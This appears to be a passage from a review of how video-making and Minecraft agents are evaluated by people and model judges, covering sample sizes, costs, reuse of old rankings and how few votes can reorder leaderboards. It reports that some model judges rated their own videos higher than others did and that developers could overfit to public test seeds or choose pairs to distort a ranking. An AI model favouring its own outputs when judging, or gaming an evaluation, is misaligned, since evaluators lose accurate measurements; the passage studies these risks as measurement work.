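Three of the judge models also took part as agents, so their ratings could be checked for self-preference. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol rated their own videos about 0.2 points higher than the other judges did, while Gemini 4 Argon showed no clear preference. Gemini 3.8 Flash's difference may partly reflect leniency, because it also rated other weak agents generously. Removing each agent's own model from its judges swapped only the last two agents in the ranking, whose scores were almost equal.

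Diao and colleagues also deliberately damaged videos and had Gemini 4 Argon judge them, using 15 videos for each kind of damage. The model's responses mentioned blurred, frozen, blacked-out, covered and mirrored pictures every time, but mentioned a missing stretch of sound in only 7 of the 15 videos. Its responses never mentioned soundtrack delays of half a second or one and a half seconds, and often praised the synchronisation in those videos.

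The judge did not always change its marks for specific requirements when it noticed a defect. It reported every mirrored video but still passed most of the requirements that mirroring should have broken. An evaluator who reads only the list of passes would miss such a problem, even though the judge had described it.

### When a ranking is better than its verdicts

A judge that is often wrong about individual videos can still rank agents correctly, for the same reason that editors who disagree can. Suppose people prefer agent A's video to agent B's on 70 percent of tasks, and the judge matches their choice 73 percent of the time, whichever agent they prefer. The judge will then prefer A on 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27, or about 59 percent of tasks. Over 239 tasks, it would almost certainly rank A first. If people preferred A on only 52 percent of tasks, the judge would prefer A on about 51 percent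 and rank the agents correctly only about three times in five.

The example assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to which agent made the video, but in practice they were related. The judges in Diao and colleagues' study chose GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points more often than people did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points less often. These were the two weakest agents in people's comparisons, so the errors affected only the last two places, but the same errors near the top would have produced the wrong winner.

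The human ranking was also uncertain. People's comparisons did not separate the top two agents, or adjacent agents in the middle of the ranking. A rank correlation of 0.98 across nine agents is therefore partly due to luck, and it covers only videos that played. When the researchers scored missing videos as zero, the correlation fell to 0.77, because people had never seen the failures.

For a comparison from outside agent research, *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems, mostly video generators, that turn a written list of camera shots into a video. Its final score combines eleven automatic measures, four of them scored by a model judge. The final score ranked the systems much as people did in pairwise comparisons, with a correlation of 0.87.

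Averaging over videos does not always improve a measure's correlation with people's ratings. For physical plausibility, which a model judged, the correlation was 0.31 for individual videos and 0.66 for the systems' averages. For technical picture quality, which a specialised network measured, it fell from 0.40 to 0.31. With 14 systems, this fall could be due to chance, but it could also occur if the network consistently overrated some systems' style of picture.

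Huang and colleagues report that the average of five people's ratings had a reliability of 0.68 to 0.97, depending on the question, with lower reliability for questions about appearance than for those about matters such as the timing of cuts. If these figures describe the five-person averages, as the wording suggests, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of one person's ratings at about 0.30 for the least reliable question and 0.87 for the most reliable. When a model judge seems poor at rating appearance, the cause may partly be inconsistency in the human ratings it is trying to predict.

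The researchers replaced the model judge with one from another company on the four measures it scores directly and left the other seven unchanged. The final ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.996 between the two versions, but the correlations on the four rescored measures ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so this result doesn't replace a comparison with people.

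### Model judges for gameplay

The BASALT team proposed using BEDD's comparisons to develop automatic judges of Minecraft play. Earlier attempts in other games had mixed results. DeepMind's network for the Playroom did little better than guessing when it judged individual episodes by the best agent, though it tracked the agents' success rates well. The navigation classifiers could recognise human players but could not predict which of two agents people would find more human-like.

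Current models can watch whole videos and follow written criteria, so they may do much better. But their results on edited video are only indirect evidence of how well they would judge recordings of gameplay. An editor or a video-making agent arranges the picture and sound so that a viewer notices what matters, while the decisive moment in a gameplay recording may last a second and look unimportant. In Diao and colleagues' study, the judge that worked from still frames received at most 300 per video. For a twelve-minute house-building attempt, that would mean one frame every 2.4 seconds, so the judge could miss harm to the village.

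BEDD would allow a direct test of model judges. The test should include draws and report accuracy separately for each question, since a judge might count the animals in a pen correctly but choose the wrong house as the better fit for the village. Pairs that more than one worker judged would show how well one worker's judgments predict another's.

A judge trained on BEDD would also need to be tested on agents whose videos were all kept out of its training. The same 17 agents and human players appear throughout the collection, so a judge trained on some of GoUp's videos could learn to recognise its scripted houses and predict that they will win, as they usually do. It would then predict the remaining comparisons well without assessing the quality of the houses.

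## The cost of repeating a human evaluation and the limits of reusing an old one

A program can score a new agent overnight, but each new round of human judgments takes time and money. The table shows the amount of human judging required for each evaluation described so far, with hours or money where known.

| Evaluation | What people judged | Who judged | Draws allowed | Several judgments of the same attempts | Amount of judging |
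|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT 2021 | Two agents' videos | About eight contractors | Yes | Not reported | Thousands of comparisons |
| BASALT 2022 (BEDD) | Two agents' videos | 65 online workers | Yes | Only by chance | 3,049 comparisons, 273 hours, $14,849 |
| Standardised Test Suite | Success or failure in one video | DeepMind's raters | No comparison | Not reported | 1,600 videos and at most 31 hours per agent |
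| Navigation Turing Test | Which of two players was human | 60 Microsoft employees | No | 30 per pair | 600 judgments |
| RoboArena | Two robot attempts | Evaluators at seven universities | Yes | No | 612 comparisons |
| RoboColosseum, Open Track | Two robot attempts | Up to 30 operators | Yes | No | 5,699 comparisons |
| TIMELINE-BENCH | An agent's video and a professional's | 43 video editors | Yes | Three per pair | 2,582 judgments |

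BEDD's price of $4.87 per comparison is the only one here based on actual spending, so the calculations below use it. Robot comparisons probably cost more, since someone has to set up the scene and run both agents.

### How many comparisons a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that raters prefer a new agent to an old one. Leave draws aside for the moment, and let p be the new agent's true win rate in comparisons that have a winner. The developer then needs about

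n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

comparisons with a winner. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between two equal agents to 5 percent, counting errors in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a win rate of 60 percent, the fraction is about 13.9, and its square is 194.

Draws raise the number. BEDD's highest draw rate was 44.2 percent, on the pen task, and the figure given for 2021 is 80 percent.

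| True win rate | Comparisons with a winner | Total at 44.2% draws | Cost | Total at 80% draws | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,404 | $6,800 | 3,915 | $19,100 |
| 60% | 194 | 348 | $1,700 | 970 | $4,700 |
| 70% | 47 | 85 | $410 | 235 | $1,100 |
| 80% | 20 | 36 | $180 | 100 | $490 |

Detecting a win rate half as far above 50 percent costs roughly four times as much. Testing all four BASALT tasks also raises the cost. Detecting a 60 percent win rate on every task would take about 1,240 comparisons, or $6,000, given each task's draw rate.

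A statistically clear result can also matter little in practice. If 80 percent of comparisons are draws and the new agent wins 60 percent of the rest, raters prefer the new agent in 12 percent of all comparisons and the old one in 8 percent. A developer who reports only the 60 percent hides that raters saw no difference in most comparisons.

These numbers apply to one pair of agents chosen in advance. BEDD's pool of 17 agents contains 136 pairs, and testing each at the 5 percent level would produce about seven false differences if all the agents were equal. At 348 comparisons per pair, this would also cost $230,000 for a single task.

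BEDD collected an average of about 5.6 comparisons per pair of agents on each task, of which about 3.5 had a winner. Even five wins out of five are not significant at the 5 percent level, because one of two equally good agents would win all five 6 percent of the time. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the rating model, which estimates how an agent would do against a particular opponent from its results against all the others. This is a sensible way to use so few comparisons, but it supports a claim such as "UniTeam beats voggite" much less strongly than a direct test of that pair would.

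The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent and that each has the same probability of a given outcome. BEDD's comparisons were not independent, because some workers made hundreds of them and the same videos appeared repeatedly.

### Why extra raters do not replace extra episodes

Milani and colleagues' 2022 retrospective refers to 10 evaluation seeds, while BEDD lists 11 for each task. Neither gives the number of videos per agent. If there is one per seed, the 17 agents and human players have at most 187 videos per task, or 748 in all. Each of the 3,049 comparisons used two videos, so each video would have appeared about eight times. The released file lists both videos in every comparison, so a short script could find the exact number.

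More votes on the same videos reduce the error that comes from raters' differing tastes. They don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of worlds or from an agent's luck on the day of recording. Suppose R raters compare two agents on each of S seeds, and each agent has one video per seed. The standard error of the win rate is then given by

(standard error)² = V₁ / S + V₂ / (S × R)

where V₁ measures how much the share of raters preferring the first agent varies from seed to seed, and V₂ measures how much raters disagree about the same two videos. Extra raters shrink only the second term.

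For example, suppose 90 percent of raters prefer agent A on half of the seeds and 30 percent do on the other half. Agent A's overall win rate is 60 percent, V₁ is 0.09 and V₂ is 0.15.

| Seeds | Raters per seed | Judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 3.5 points |
| 11 | 18 | 198 | 9.5 points |
| 11 | 100 | 1,100 | 9.1 points |
| 11 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 9.0 points |

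On 11 seeds, 198 judgments give about as much information as 27 independent ones. No number of extra votes on those seeds would establish A's ten-point lead, but one vote on each of 198 seeds probably would. The example assumes a strong seed effect. If the two shares were 70 and 50 percent instead, the error for 18 raters on 11 seeds would fall to 4.6 points. An analyst could estimate the real effect from BEDD's answers.

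TrueSkill treats 90 comparisons on 11 seeds as 90 independent games, so its error bars are probably too narrow for estimating how the agents would do in other worlds. This doesn't matter to the few readers who care only about these particular videos.

The best balance depends on prices. If a new pair of episodes costs c₁ and a judgment costs c₂, the most efficient number of raters per pair is

R = √( (c₁ / c₂) × (V₂ / V₁) )

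In Minecraft, running two programs on a new seed costs little compared with a $4.87 judgment, so one rater per pair is usually best. If a pair of robot attempts cost six times as much as a judgment of the recordings, about three raters per pair would be best for the same V₁ and V₂. Having several raters per pair also helps measure agreement, but only a sample of the pairs needs them.

Using new seeds also takes some effort and money. On the pen task, the game may place the agent in a snowy village without animals, so the organisers had to choose seeds with suitable animals nearby. Anyone who wants a human standard has to pay people to play on the new seeds.

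### Adding an agent to an old ranking

Milani and colleagues released tools to let researchers place a new agent on BEDD's leaderboard without repeating every human evaluation: the web page on which raters answer the questions, code for calculating the ratings, and an interface for adding or removing agents. The tools reduce the work of setting up an evaluation, but the new agent still needs human judgments, which the benchmark's rules require for final results.

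Each member of BEDD's pool took part in about 359 comparisons, or 90 per task. Giving a new agent the same number would cost about $1,750 and take raters 32 hours. Repeating the whole evaluation with 18 agents and the same number of comparisons per agent would cost about $15,700, so reusing the old comparisons would save about $14,000.

The saving is real, but 90 comparisons are only enough to reliably detect large differences. At BEDD's average draw rate, about 56 of them would have a winner. Even if all 90 were against a single opponent, the new agent would need a true win rate of about 68 percent to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Detecting the small improvement that a new version usually makes over the last would take more comparisons.

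Reuse also brings several problems that a fresh evaluation avoids.

**The scores depend on the pool.** As Shah and colleagues warned after the 2021 contest, scores have no meaning outside the group of agents compared, and adding an agent changes the others' standardised scores. If an agent three standard deviations above the average joined the house ranking, GoUp's score would fall from 1.11 to about 0.79, even though nobody had judged its houses again. A developer can avoid this by reporting the estimated chance of beating a named agent instead of a standardised score.

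**New raters may judge differently from old ones.** The switch from contractors to online workers may explain part of the fall in BASALT's draw rate between 2021 and 2022. If the new raters call draws more readily than the old ones did, a strong new agent will appear closer in skill to its opponents than it is. In a reused ranking, this error mainly affects the new agent, because the old agents' results come mostly from the old raters.

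Milani and colleagues published the test seeds so that everyone would use the same worlds. This means a developer can load each seed, find the nearest cave and train an agent on the route. The rules forbid giving an agent anything but the picture on the screen, but an agent that has memorised the route can follow it from the picture alone. Honest developers can also overfit by repeatedly testing on these seeds and keeping whichever version does best. Milani and colleagues warned that releasing all the data and code could lead to overfitting and a false signal of progress.

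The old videos make this problem harder to avoid. A fair comparison needs both agents on the same seed, so a developer who uses the stored videos must also use the public seeds, which are so few that they limit the precision of the comparison. The developer could instead run the old agents again. At least five 2022 teams, including GoUp and UniTeam, have public code, so this may be possible if the software still works.

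**Strong new agents have few opponents of similar strength.** In 2022, the best program averaged 0.73 and the weaker human player averaged 2.17, with nobody in between. An agent between them would beat nearly all the programs and lose to both people, and such predictable results provide little information about its strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, estimating the difference in log strength between two agents with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons if they are equal, about 530 if one wins 95 percent of the time and about 2,500 if it wins 99 percent. Ryu and colleagues' agent Mirror, which finds caves almost as often as people do, would have this problem on the cave task.

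### How few votes can reorder a ranking

Another way to test an old ranking is to find how few votes would have to be removed to change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to several public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a request, read answers from two language models and vote for one or call a tie.

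Huang and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model and estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models, because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. They then remove the votes that most support the gap and refit the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order actually changes. On about 50,000 votes, the procedure takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

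Removing two of Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

Upsets have this much influence because of how the model is fitted. If the other models' strengths stay fixed, removing one loss raises a model's log strength by about

p / Σ p(1 − p)

where p on top is the chance the model had of winning that comparison, and the sum runs over all its comparisons. A loss to an equal has a p of 0.5, and a loss to a very weak opponent has a p close to 1, so removing the second moves the rating almost twice as far.

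The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that Chatbot Arena's votes are worthless. Overturning a large lead requires removing more votes, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. Suppose the sum in the formula is 400, which might take 2,000 comparisons. The standard error of the log strength is then about 0.05, and a lead of two standard errors is 0.1. Each removed vote can move the log strength by up to 1/400, so removing about 40 well-chosen votes, or 2 percent of the total, could erase a lead that had passed a significance test.

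*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing and adding votes. The table shows the fewest changes each search found that would replace the top-ranked model or player.

| Ranking | Votes or matches | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
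|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The two studies agree on the smaller datasets but differ tenfold on WebDev Arena. Approximations in their searches and different treatment of draws may both contribute to the difference. Because of the approximations, each search can miss a smaller set of votes that would change the ranking, so the reported numbers are upper limits on how many votes are needed. For the same reason, a search that fails to change the ranking does not prove that the ranking is secure.

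Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a harder target, requiring the lower-ranked model to end up so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Meeting this target took about 13 times as many changes on average. For MT-bench's second and third places, it took 62 removals instead of 13, still less than 2 percent of the votes.

Random changes are much less harmful than worst-case ones. On the Chatbot Arena data, removing or reversing 30 random votes hardly affected the ranking. Worst-case results therefore show possible failures rather than typical ones. Careless voting can still matter on a larger scale. In earlier research that Huang and colleagues discuss, replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

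BEDD is probably more fragile than MT-bench, which is close to it in size and was the hardest of the language-model rankings to change. MT-bench had only six models, so each took part in about 1,100 comparisons, while each member of BEDD's pool took part in about 90 per task. MT-bench also used expert judges and 80 questions that its designers wrote to separate the models. Huang and colleagues suggest that these choices explain its stability.

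BEDD's human players lead the programs by a wide margin, which should survive the loss of a few votes. UniTeam and voggite had averages only 0.07 apart, so losing a few votes may well change their order. BEDD's answers are public, so anyone could check this task by task. The organisers filtered out 417 answers, a far larger share of the total than the worst-case removals in any of these rankings, although they did not choose those answers for their effect on the order.

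Using a model judge instead of human voters would not necessarily make the top ranking more stable. On Chatbot Arena's requests, changing the leader took 9 of 49,938 model-judge votes, a slightly larger share than for human votes. On MT-bench, it took 40 of 2,400, a smaller share than for human votes. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and model judges.

### Anchors, repeated pairs and better-chosen pairs

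An evaluation with a changing pool can include some old agents in every new round as anchors. Chatbot Arena fixes the score of one model at 1,114 and places the others relative to it. This gives the scale a fixed point, but it doesn't show that old and new raters have the same preferences. Checking that requires at least two anchors and enough new comparisons between them to see whether the gap between their scores has changed.

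Comparing old anchors again to check whether raters' standards have changed is expensive. If one anchor wins about 75 percent of the time, estimating its win rate to within ten points takes about 72 comparisons with a winner, or 115 in all at BEDD's average draw rate. That costs $560 for one pair of anchors on one task. The old win rate may be less certain than the new one, since BEDD has only about six comparisons per pair and task. Anchors from opposite ends of the ranking would have a clearer old result, but they would reveal only large changes in raters' standards.

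Anchors should also remain in the pool, because removing an agent can change the order of the others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential member from each of seven rankings, together with all its comparisons. In the Chatbot Arena data, 28 models changed rank, one of them by ten places. The MT-bench ranking did not change, although the removed model had taken part in 30 percent of the comparisons. Agents that had been compared with the most others tended to have the most influence, so retiring one from a leaderboard will probably change the order of some that remain.

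A second remedy is to have new raters judge some of the old pairs of videos. Rejudging 100 pairs would cost $487 and would probably detect a change in the draw rate if it were 14 percentage points or more. It would also show how often the new verdicts match the old ones. But without a figure for how often the original workers agreed with one another, 65 percent agreement could mean either that the raters have changed or that the pairs are hard to judge.

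Choosing pairs more carefully can save money. Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked the twelve extra comparisons that their model predicted would most reduce the uncertainty about one competitor. Its confidence interval narrowed by 0.17 to 0.72 percent, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 0.08 percent for random pairs. They filled in each result from the current ranking instead of asking anyone to judge, so the test was artificial. Close pairs also produce more draws, and an agent may have no close opponent to be paired with. For an agent between GoUp and the human players, the best solution is to add other recent agents of similar strength, which means paying to compare those as well.

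The choice of pairs can also distort a ranking. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' tests, nine extra comparisons were enough to change Chatbot Arena's leader, even when the stronger model won all of them. A developer who reuses BEDD recruits the raters, chooses the opponents and decides when to stop, so has more control over the result than a contest entrant had. The developer could guard against such distortion by publishing the number of comparisons and the rule for choosing pairs in advance, then releasing every answer.

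Huang and colleagues also recommend asking raters how confident they are, so that less confident votes can count for less. This would add little to the cost, but it may not help much, because in the 2023 navigation study, raters who were only guessing were as confident as raters who were usually right. Huang and colleagues also recommend test material that separates the competitors more clearly. For BASALT, this could mean dropping seeds on which every agent fails, which would reduce the number of draws. But the remaining seeds would no longer represent the worlds the game normally generates, and a later agent might succeed on the dropped ones.
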